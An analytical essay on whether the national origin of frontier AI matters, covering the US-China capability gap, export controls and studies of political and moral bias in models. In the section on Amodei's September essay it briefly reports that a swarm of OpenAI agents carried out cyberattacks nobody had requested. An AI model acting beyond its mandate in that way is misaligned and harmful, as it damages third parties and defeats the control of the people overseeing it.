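# Whether It Matters, Beyond Security, Which Country Builds the Most Advanced AI

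## What is claimed about national origin, and by whom

Governments and AI companies often claim that the world will be better or worse off depending on which country builds the most capable AI. In practice, they mean the United States or China, whose companies make nearly all of the strongest general-purpose AI systems. American officials and several American developers use the claim to argue for limits on what China may buy, for faster building at home and, since September 2026, for limits on how much the industry slows down. The Chinese government presents its AI as something for everyone, and Chinese state media treat the American argument as a cover for containing China. Much of the dispute is about weapons and espionage. The rest is about AI's effects on ordinary life: what the systems tell people, who watches whom, who earns the money and who can suddenly lose access.

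### What gives an AI system a country

A system's national origin is the country whose law and government its developer answers to, normally where the developer has its headquarters. The owners, staff, chips and servers may all be somewhere else.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has its headquarters in Beijing. By its own account, international investors hold about 60 per cent of its shares, and its AI research group employs people in Singapore and the United States as well as China. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and its rival Alibaba train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was possible because US law covered the sale of the chips but not their remote use. Washington restricted remote use in November 2026, according to The Straits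 Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*, which also reports that ByteDance plans its largest data centre outside China in Brazil. A ByteDance model still counts as Chinese because the Chinese government can give the company orders and punish it for refusing, but the US government plainly has some power over the company too.

Origin can also be judged by ownership. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said that the company refuses to supply its models to firms anywhere in the world whose majority owners have their headquarters in China or other restricted places. A firm in Singapore can therefore fail this test. Judging origin by staff would give odd results, since researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025 (Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). The location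 of a developer's headquarters is the better test for most purposes, since the usual worry is what a government can make the developer do.

### How developers build a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web, and picks up language, facts and habits of argument. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, which turns it into an assistant and determines much of what it will say and refuse.

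The distinction matters because the first stage is hardly national at all. American and Chinese developers pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, web, as Qian points out; Chinese-language pages make up only about 1.1 per cent of it. Post-training leaves more room for a developer's own choices, and it has grown enormously. Qian cites an estimate that its share of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026, while the share of pretraining fell from 67 per cent to 7. (Much of this goes into teaching skills such as programming, so the figures don't measure how far a government could bend a model.)

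Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. Most leading Chinese developers have done this with their best models, while most leading American ones have not. The maker of an open-weight model cannot switch off the copies, and anyone who downloads it can post-train it again. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* gives the example of Cursor, an American maker of programming tools that built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one. Cursor's model is American by the definition above, although a Chinese company did the pretraining.

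American models also influence Chinese ones through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of distilling American models on a large scale. A Chinese model trained this way has partly learned from American post-training.

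Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries. They are the main American tool for slowing China's AI development, because Chinese developers lack computing power ("compute") more than anything else. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American designer, in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

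### Who leads in December 2026

American developers lead by roughly six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and every frontier model on that index since 2023 has been American. On average, the best Chinese model has scored about as well as the best American model did seven months earlier, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

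Most other estimates fall in the same range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Decoder notes that the centre found a widening gap, while an independent index showed a steady one. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was reporting a gap of up to nine months.

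The gap looks quite different when it is expressed as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. But a percentage gap means little unless the reader knows how far apart scores on that scale usually are. On the index that Ahmed uses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower. The lag in time is a better measure here, and it shows that the two countries are not at parity.

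The American lead is harder to measure than "seven months" suggests, for two reasons. First, such figures are based on release dates, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this. It also argues that Chinese developers, with about a sixteenth of the compute, would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Second, single releases move the rankings a lot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, whose report The Straits Times carried, expect November's chip restrictions to widen the gap in 2027.

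### The security argument, and what remains without it

The security argument is that a model that can find and exploit software flaws is a weapon as well as a product, and the state with authority over its developer can have it first. Anthropic offers its own Claude Mythos Preview as an example. With early access to that model in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before the defenders had anything like it. Similar reasoning applies to drone swarms and weapons research, and because strong AI speeds up work on chips and on AI itself, a small early lead may grow. The argument requires only that two armed states distrust each other, whatever anyone thinks of their companies, so a planner in Beijing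 can make the same argument about Washington.

Even if neither state could ever use AI to attack or coerce the other, it might still matter who was ahead. A model could reflect the values of the country that made it, or omit what that country's government wants omitted. The leader's technology could make political repression easier at home and abroad. Most of the income could go to one country, and others might depend on it for a service that it can withdraw. Developers in one country might take more care than those in the other. And whoever leads at the decisive time could have disproportionate influence over how people are governed for a very long time afterwards. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others, although people who argue that it matters who leads tend to treat them as one.

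### What American companies and officials say

The most developed version of this claim is in Anthropic's May 2026 paper, which starts from the premise that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for how people build and use it. The paper argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, who are costly and sometimes refuse orders, and that powerful AI may remove that need. It also argues that a close race would make companies and governments less cautious.

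Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. "Intelligence" is about who develops the most capable models, and "domestic adoption" is about who puts them to use in the economy and the state. "Global distribution" is about whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world uses. "Resilience" is about which countries stay politically stable while AI disrupts their economies. Anthropic ranks intelligence first, but grants that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

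In the first of two scenarios for 2028, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, Chinese firms sell almost only to a small group of autocracies, and democracies set the norms. In the second, the United States has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted them quickly, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries.

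The second scenario's gap of a few months is close to what Epoch AI already measures, so on the intelligence front the paper's bad future looks much like the present, except that AI is far stronger. China does not lead in this scenario, although the post introducing the paper mentions China "even overtaking America". The paper is therefore comparing a large American lead with a small one, and an argument about the dangers of Chinese leadership doesn't settle that comparison. The paper also sometimes blurs "democracies" with "America". In the good scenario every frontier developer is in the United States, so French or Indian voters would have no more formal control over those companies than Chinese citizens would.

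ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, the first being that the contest will be decided within two years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the paper has moved the date to 2028. A slip of a year or so is small for a technology forecast, and AI has advanced very fast in 2026. But the policy advice is urgent only if the chance to secure a lasting lead will soon pass, and the paper says more about how near powerful AI is than about why a country that came second in 2028 could not catch up in 2030.

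Amodei had set out the underlying plan, which he called an entente strategy, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its own supply of chips and denying them to adversaries. It would use the lead for military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until the remaining adversaries were better off accepting the offer than holding out. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, reads the strategy as a route to peaceful reform inside China, where AI would break through censorship and an informed public would then bring about the reform. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's politics; his main reason is that nobody knows how to control the kind of AI the coalition would be racing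 to build. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to the closed membership. It argues that a body that governs only its members cannot deal with a biological weapon designed with a model's help, because such a weapon would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition.

Amodei's position has since changed, and so has China's role in it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he held that slowing AI down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026) compares that essay with the later one. In the January essay, Amodei also asked democracies not to use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries, conceding that an American origin guarantees nothing by itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns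 democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* focuses on this caveat.

By September, Amodei was asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives as reasons that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators permanently inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argues that in the second step, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead, so he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer.

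In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that a "lead in AI" can mean different things. One country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and he argues that what matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other. He also finds a tension in Amodei's essay, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same AI as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. The tension is real, but it does not defeat Amodei's argument, because he says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would dominate militarily if they kept it.

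OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the future of AI would be either democratic, led by the United States and its allies, or authoritarian, and that there was no third option. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI likewise contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. "Democratic" here describes the government that the company answers to; nobody votes on what the model does, and the company can sell to anyone the law allows. The first partner in OpenAI's programme for spreading "democratic AI" abroad, in May 2025, was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. Altman has also backed the September proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing that the industry needs to pace the frontier.

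The US government talks more about winning than about democracy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, it argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and it tells agencies to promote the export of American chips, models and applications as a package. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic warns in its paper against the image of a race, because a race suggests a finish line and Anthropic expects the contest to continue without one.

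In Congress, the claim is about dependence. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, and that publishing their weights is a strategy to make other countries dependent.

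### What China and other countries say

The Chinese government presents the same exports as a gift. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, says AI can be an international public good that benefits humanity. The plan calls for open-source cooperation and help for developing countries, and gives the United Nations a central role. At the 2026 conference, China again spoke of shaping AI's values by the common values of all humanity and of helping the Global South overcome the digital divide, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守* (2026).

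The Chinese case also includes an argument that origin matters. The commentary from a Beijing journal of ideas, carried by Huxiu, says that the United States controls much of the world's computing, payments and software and can use them as a weapon, as it did when it restricted Russia's access after the invasion of Ukraine. It presents Chinese AI as loosening a monopoly. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a Cold War manual and accused him of seeking to contain China behind technical barriers and regulatory monopolies. American critics also allege self-interested motives.

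The Chinese argument has a real basis, since export controls are an open use of the power it describes. Its weak point is the phrase about common values, which leaves open who decides what they are. The two countries' views of distribution are nearly mirror images. The House committee sees a Chinese plot to create dependence, while Anthropic recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad so that China finds no foothold there. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta could reasonably conclude that either offer would make it dependent on a foreign supplier.

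Many such governments want neither power to set the terms. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working on AI with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies). Kumari, writing from New Delhi, worries that the more Washington and Beijing treat AI as a race between themselves, the less influence everyone else will have over the rules. One response is sovereign AI, capacity that a country controls itself and that no foreign company or government can withdraw. People who take this view agree that origin matters a great deal, but they don't accept that the United States and China are the only options.

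### What any such claim has to show

All these positions depend on the same chain of four claims. National origin must change how the developer behaves, that behaviour must change the system or the terms on which people can use it, that change must make a difference to people's lives, and the difference must last. Bauschard, borrowing a term from competitive debating, calls Amodei's case about China an "incomplete link chain", and the criticism fits many statements on the subject, including Chinese ones.

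Each link between a developer's country and people's lives can fail. National origin may not change a developer much if companies in both countries compete for the same customers and test scores. A developer under pressure from its government may still produce a system much like its rivals', because both were trained on the same web data or one was distilled from the other. If the weights are public, a user abroad can retrain the model. Terms of use are harder to avoid, since Anthropic's, for example, bar Chinese-owned companies from using Claude. Even if the systems do differ, the difference may hardly affect people's lives if they can choose among several models, or if the harm in question doesn't require a model near the frontier.

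As a rough illustration, someone who gives each of the four links a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier links hold, should give the whole chain 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. This probability will differ between outcomes, so a person can reasonably be confident about censorship and doubtful about income. A low probability can also justify a lot of effort when the stakes are high enough, as they are for long-run political power.

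The measured gap matters most in judging how long the effects of a lead will last. If American and Chinese models stay about seven months apart, the follower will match each of the leader's capabilities within a year, and most effects of being first will fade. The exceptions are things established in those seven months that later competition cannot undo, such as a standard that everyone has adopted, a data centre with a thirty-year contract, or a government that has made itself impossible to remove.

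## Whether models carry the values of the country that made them

A common worry is that foreign AI will pass on foreign values to its users. "Values" can mean at least three things. Everyday moral values concern ordinary conduct, such as whether divorce or smacking a child is acceptable. Positions on international disputes concern which country was in the right, for example when one shot down another's aircraft. Political ideology concerns how to run a society, including how high the minimum wage should be. A model's answers could resemble an American's on divorce and a Chinese official's on the South China Sea, so each kind of value needs its own evidence.

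Pretraining could supply any of the three. Training data that is mostly in English contains far more American than Chinese arguments about abortion, more Western than Chinese reporting on territorial disputes, and many political opinions from people who post in English. Post-training could then shift whatever the model learned from this data. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratings developers use reflect the raters' cultural backgrounds. Developers also make moral and political choices when they write rules about harm and fairness, and a government can demand particular positions. Since 2023, China has required its developers to build socialist values into their models.

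The language of the question has its effect later, when somebody uses the model. Chinese and English writers describe the same island or politician in different terms, and a question in Chinese may make the model draw more on what Chinese writers have written, whoever built it. The user, not the developer's government, chooses the language. If language explained all the differences, Chinese and American models would reflect Chinese views equally when asked the same question in Chinese.

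### Everyday moral values

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of Chinese and American people. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well 36 statements describe them, including one about teaching children loyalty to their country. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, in which respondents rate how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are on a scale from 1 to 10. About 1,000 people had answered the first survey and about 5,200 the second. Each model answered each survey 20 times under every condition, and the researchers averaged the results.

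They then calculated how similar each model's answers were to each person's, after removing any general tendency to give high or low marks. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. All 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, similarity to Chinese respondents was .30 lower than similarity to Americans. The maker's country changed this gap by .03, from about .315 for the American models to about .285 for the Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers detected no effect of the maker's country on the gap.

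Most of the gap comes from a few subjects. The models and the Americans agreed more strongly than the Chinese respondents with statements about protecting others from harm. They also considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to less justifiable. The Chinese models were on average slightly more permissive about homosexuality than the American ones, which is the opposite of what people worried about Chinese values would expect.

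Haslett and colleagues also tried asking in Chinese and telling the models that they were Chinese. On the World Values Survey, asking in the respondents' language raised the similarity between the models' answers and theirs by .042, and telling the models they shared the respondents' nationality raised it by .038. Using a model made in the respondents' country raised it by only .008. The language of the question therefore mattered about five times as much as the maker's country, and none of these changes came close to closing the gap.

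The surveys have some problems. Five models refused some of the World Values Survey questions, so the main analysis leaves them out. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, which suggests that the questionnaire doesn't separate the two populations well (although every model leaned much further towards the Americans). And a comparison with only two countries can't show that the models are specifically American. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* summarises an earlier study that compared five GPT models with survey data from many countries and placed the models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, so a Dane might find them as familiar as a Texan does, or more so.

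### Why Chinese models answer like Americans

Developers keep their training data secret, so Haslett and colleagues could only suggest causes. The simplest is that developers train their models on much of the same web text. About half of all web text is in English, and a developer that needs as much text as possible will use it, whatever the company's nationality.

Another possible explanation is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Besides facts and working methods, the answers show which requests the stronger model treats as harmful, where it hedges, and how it weighs a child's obedience against the child's safety. The new model learns all of this too unless the developer filters it out. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and users have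 seen DeepSeek's model call itself GPT-4. This makes distillation a plausible explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the moral similarity it accounts for. It also can't explain why the American models lean the way they do.

Haslett and colleagues also suggest that Chinese developers adopted American methods. Developers commonly post-train a model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire measures as care. A Chinese company that trains a model this way may therefore give it an American moral emphasis, even without copying any American answers.

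The cause of the similarity matters a lot to the question of who leads. If the cause is the shared web or a shared method, Chinese models would probably keep much the same everyday morals even if China moved ahead. If the main cause is distillation, the similarity depends on America's lead, because a Chinese developer in front would have no stronger American model to distill. American developers might then start distilling Chinese models. Haslett and colleagues' figure of .03 is for Chinese models built by developers who were behind, so it may understate how different Chinese models would be if China led.

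### Political ideology

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. The study, published in a journal in 2026, covers 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Because models answer direct questions about politics inconsistently, the researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from Edward Snowden to heads of state, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

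Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively favourably, and the ratings from Arab countries' models differed most from the rest. In a comparison of Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the American models mostly favoured Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the models also answered in different languages, this comparison overstates the effect of the maker's country alone.

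There were also large differences within countries. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's, which mainly serves the Chinese market, leaned towards central planning, while Alibaba's, which competes abroad, was more favourable to the United States and Europe. "Creators" is the right word in the paper's title because companies in the same country can build models with different ideologies.

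Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether models carry the values of the country that made them. He gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who agree with them. It asks, for example, whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Because 184 members of the Swiss parliament had answered the same questions, he could place the models among the parties. All 66 landed in a small area left of the parliament's centre, and he found no effect of country of origin (p = 0.872). If origin made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap between countries at least this large 87 per cent of the time.

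A high p-value doesn't prove that two groups are the same, and Barmettler acknowledges that his tests could miss small effects. He also gave the models the questionnaire only in German. But the models were grouped tightly, which limits how large an effect he could have missed. Along the main left-right line, the 66 models varied less than politicians did within four of the six main parties.

Barmettler also had eight leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The leftward lean disappeared, and most models sided more with centrist parties than with any others. In German, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek voted yes on 45 and 54 per cent of the proposals, close to the American models GPT-5.4 (48) and Claude (50). The exceptions were Grok, also American, which voted yes on 6 per cent, and the French model Mistral, on 17 per cent. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals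 at similar rates, which suggests a general bias against change.

These two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The Chinese and American models in Buyl and colleagues' study differed most over people such as Hong Kong dissidents, whereas the Chinese government has no reason to intervene over a Swiss minimum wage. Both results would follow if the maker's country affects a model's answers mainly on subjects that the country's government cares about.

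Barmettler treats the convergence as evidence that pretraining data is not the cause. This inference is weak, because pretraining on a shared web would also produce similar models. His better evidence is the earlier finding that models are near the political centre after pretraining and move left in post-training.

### Whose side a model takes between nations

If a model acquires its politics in post-training, comparing the same model before and after post-training should show the change. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made that comparison for seven open-weight models, each from a different developer, three Western and four Chinese. They wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. One side claims a navigation error, and the other calls the incursion deliberate. The researchers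 filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They also swapped the order of the names to cancel any preference for the first answer. The main results use the 31 scenarios on which the models' preferences were reasonably consistent between the two questions.

They recorded the probability the model gave each answer and converted it to log-odds. If a model gives probability *p* to the answer that China acted more justifiably, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means no preference, a positive score favours China, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

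Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shows the largest change. After pretraining alone it scored −0.15, and *e* to the power of −0.15 is 0.86, so the odds were about 0.9 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. After post-training it scored +2.91, which gives odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In a single scenario, that would be a move from a 46 per cent to a 95 per cent probability of siding with China. (The abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the final odds. The odds grew about 21-fold.)

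Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The exception, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly against China. This is suggestive, but the sample is small. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

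The models' final positions matched their countries of origin less closely than the shifts did. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and the other three Chinese models finished near neutral or somewhat below it. Llama and Gemma, the two American models, finished at about −1, or odds of roughly 2.7 to 1 against China. On these scenarios, then, some of the Chinese models were more even-handed than the American ones.

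The scores also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. When the researchers let the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it picked China and the other country almost equally often. The score of GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, fell from −0.10 to −2.47, which is strongly against China. People usually let a chatbot explain itself, so the scores with reasoning are probably closer to how the models answer in everyday use.

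Bladon and Bent can't say whether any developer intended these shifts, since a general effort to make a model helpful and harmless could produce them by accident. It is also possible that some of the preferences existed before post-training and their method couldn't detect them. All seven models are small (seven to nine billion parameters), and the largest models may behave differently. By design, the scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers have the least freedom.

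In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested models on tasks closer to ordinary work. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, and asked four models to write letters, reports and story plots about them in English and Chinese. Another model then judged whether each text was for or against its subject. With 36,000 requests for each model, they could compare the effect of the language with the effect of the developer's country. The table gives the percentage of texts about Chinese issues that were entirely favourable.

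| Model | Maker's country | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.3 | United States | 7.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 | China | 6.3 | 29.5 |

In English, Qwen praised China without reservation about as often as OpenAI's model did. Both American models gave such praise more often in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English. The maker's country still matters, since in Chinese the two Chinese models gave such praise much more often than the American ones.

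Lim and Röttger compared the two influences across all 60 issues by measuring how much the mix of favourable, neutral and critical texts differed, with zero meaning no difference. Changing the language produced an average difference of 0.0663, and changing the maker's country produced 0.0559. The effect of language was about 19 per cent larger, a gap that is statistically significant but not large. Language had more effect on subjects such as Xi Jinping's way of governing and China's handling of Covid-19. The maker's country had more effect on several American subjects, including US influence in Latin America and US economic policy. The study tested two models from each country, so the researchers are right to treat their findings about origin as descriptions of those models and make no claim about causes.

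### Tests on newer models

All the models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent study of national bias, tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else. For example, a user might want to displace a superior or obtain a licence that a competitor holds. The researchers varied the nationalities of the user and the other party and counted refusals. Contrary to their expectations, the bias did not follow the developer's country.

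When a request would only weaken its target, American and Chinese models were both somewhat less likely to refuse if the target was American or from an American ally than if the target was Chinese or from a Chinese ally. The effect is small, and refusal rates for the two sets of targets never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the test measured only one kind of bias, in willingness to help. But the sample is larger than Bladon and Bent's seven models, and it shows no sign that models give their developers' home countries special protection.

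In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China to analyse possible war crimes and other violations of international law, and swapped the aggressor and the victim. Every model was less even-handed about countries in real conflict or tension than about invented or uncontested ones. On a scale from 0 to 15, the extra unevenness ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemma to 2.11 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. These scores measure how differently a model treats two countries, whichever it favours, so the Qwen model's higher score doesn't show that it favours China.

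American models also rate a policy differently depending on which government endorses it. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, had models rate identical policies endorsed by different states. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reacted most to Chinese or Russian endorsement when the policy concerned security, while Gemini rated even an economic policy much lower with such an endorsement.

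In one study of United Nations resolutions, models often took different positions from the governments of the countries that made them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly had adopted without full agreement, and asked whether they would support each one. GPT-5 supported 96.1 per cent of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia supported, while DeepSeek supported 36.1 per cent. Chupilkin also estimated the models' overall positions since 2001 and compared them with those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. DeepSeek was closest to France, and the three American models were closest to Russia.

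GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of all the resolutions, so its votes don't show that it sympathises with Russia. DeepSeek, by contrast, opposed 45 per cent. Many of the resolutions affirm principles that are hard to reject on paper, such as the right to food, and the United States often votes against them for legal or strategic reasons that the text does not mention. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) reports an earlier test with a very different result. Four models were told to act as UN delegates, and OpenAI's model disagreed with China more than any of the others did. The two studies used different model versions and instructions, which was enough to move OpenAI's models from one side to the other. Neither study supports the idea that a model votes with its maker's government.

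In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested eight models, including some of the newest, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. They asked each model to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy" or "the aggressor", without saying who that was. The four Chinese models chose languages in very similar ways, which fits the idea that origin matters, but GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models. No model defaulted to its maker's language, and the most common choice was Russian. The test is exploratory, and the choice of language shows what a model associates with a word more than whom it supports. All these studies appeared before the leading models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether their results hold for those models.

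### How the results fit together

A model's country of origin has very little effect on its answers about everyday morals and ordinary domestic politics. It has more effect when the subject is that country, its critics or its rivals, but even there the user's choice of language has a comparable effect. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that language also matters for a conflict that doesn't directly involve the maker's country: the same models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question. The effect of origin also depends on how it is measured. It appears in forced choices and in long texts about China, but Martorell and colleagues didn't find it in refusals.

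This is evidence against one simple argument that leadership matters, which is that a Chinese lead would fill the world with models that teach Chinese morals. Today's Chinese models don't teach them even to Chinese users, despite a government order about socialist values. The similarity may not last, though. Bladon and Bent's result for Qwen suggests that post-training can change a model a great deal, and developers now do far more of it than they did when Alibaba built that model. A government that cared as much about divorce or corporal punishment as about its critics could probably get different answers on those subjects too. Models' refusals and false answers on censored subjects show that Beijing has so far put its effort into political control.

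### People whose culture is neither American nor Chinese

For most of the world, the similarity between American and Chinese models may matter more than the differences. People who rely on the same few sources come to write, judge and argue more alike, a process called cultural homogenisation. Barmettler describes a "diversity illusion", in which buyers can choose among models from five countries but get nearly the same politics from all of them. A school in Brazil or Indonesia that switches from an American model to a Chinese one will get mostly the same moral outlook. The outlook that could spread this way is roughly that of liberal, English-speaking and northern European societies.

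It is much less certain whether models spread these values to the people who use them. The studies here measure models, and none followed people over several years to see whether their values changed. Barmettler cites a survey in which 67 per cent of people who used the Swiss questionnaire said it had influenced their vote. But people consult that questionnaire to decide how to vote, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may never see its answers about divorce.

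The models also contain more cultural knowledge than their default answers suggest. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares three models' internal representations of 43 countries with results from the World Values Survey. Countries that a model represented as similar tended to have people with similar values. The correlation was .34 for Llama, .28 for Gemma and .52 for Qwen, compared with .25 for geographical distance alone. So a user in Nairobi can probably get a fair description of how Kenyan and Swedish attitudes differ, but it is harder to get the model to judge things as a Kenyan would. Telling models that they were Chinese barely changed their answers in Haslett and colleagues' tests, and the five GPT models stayed close to English-speaking and Protestant European values whatever culture the instructions named.

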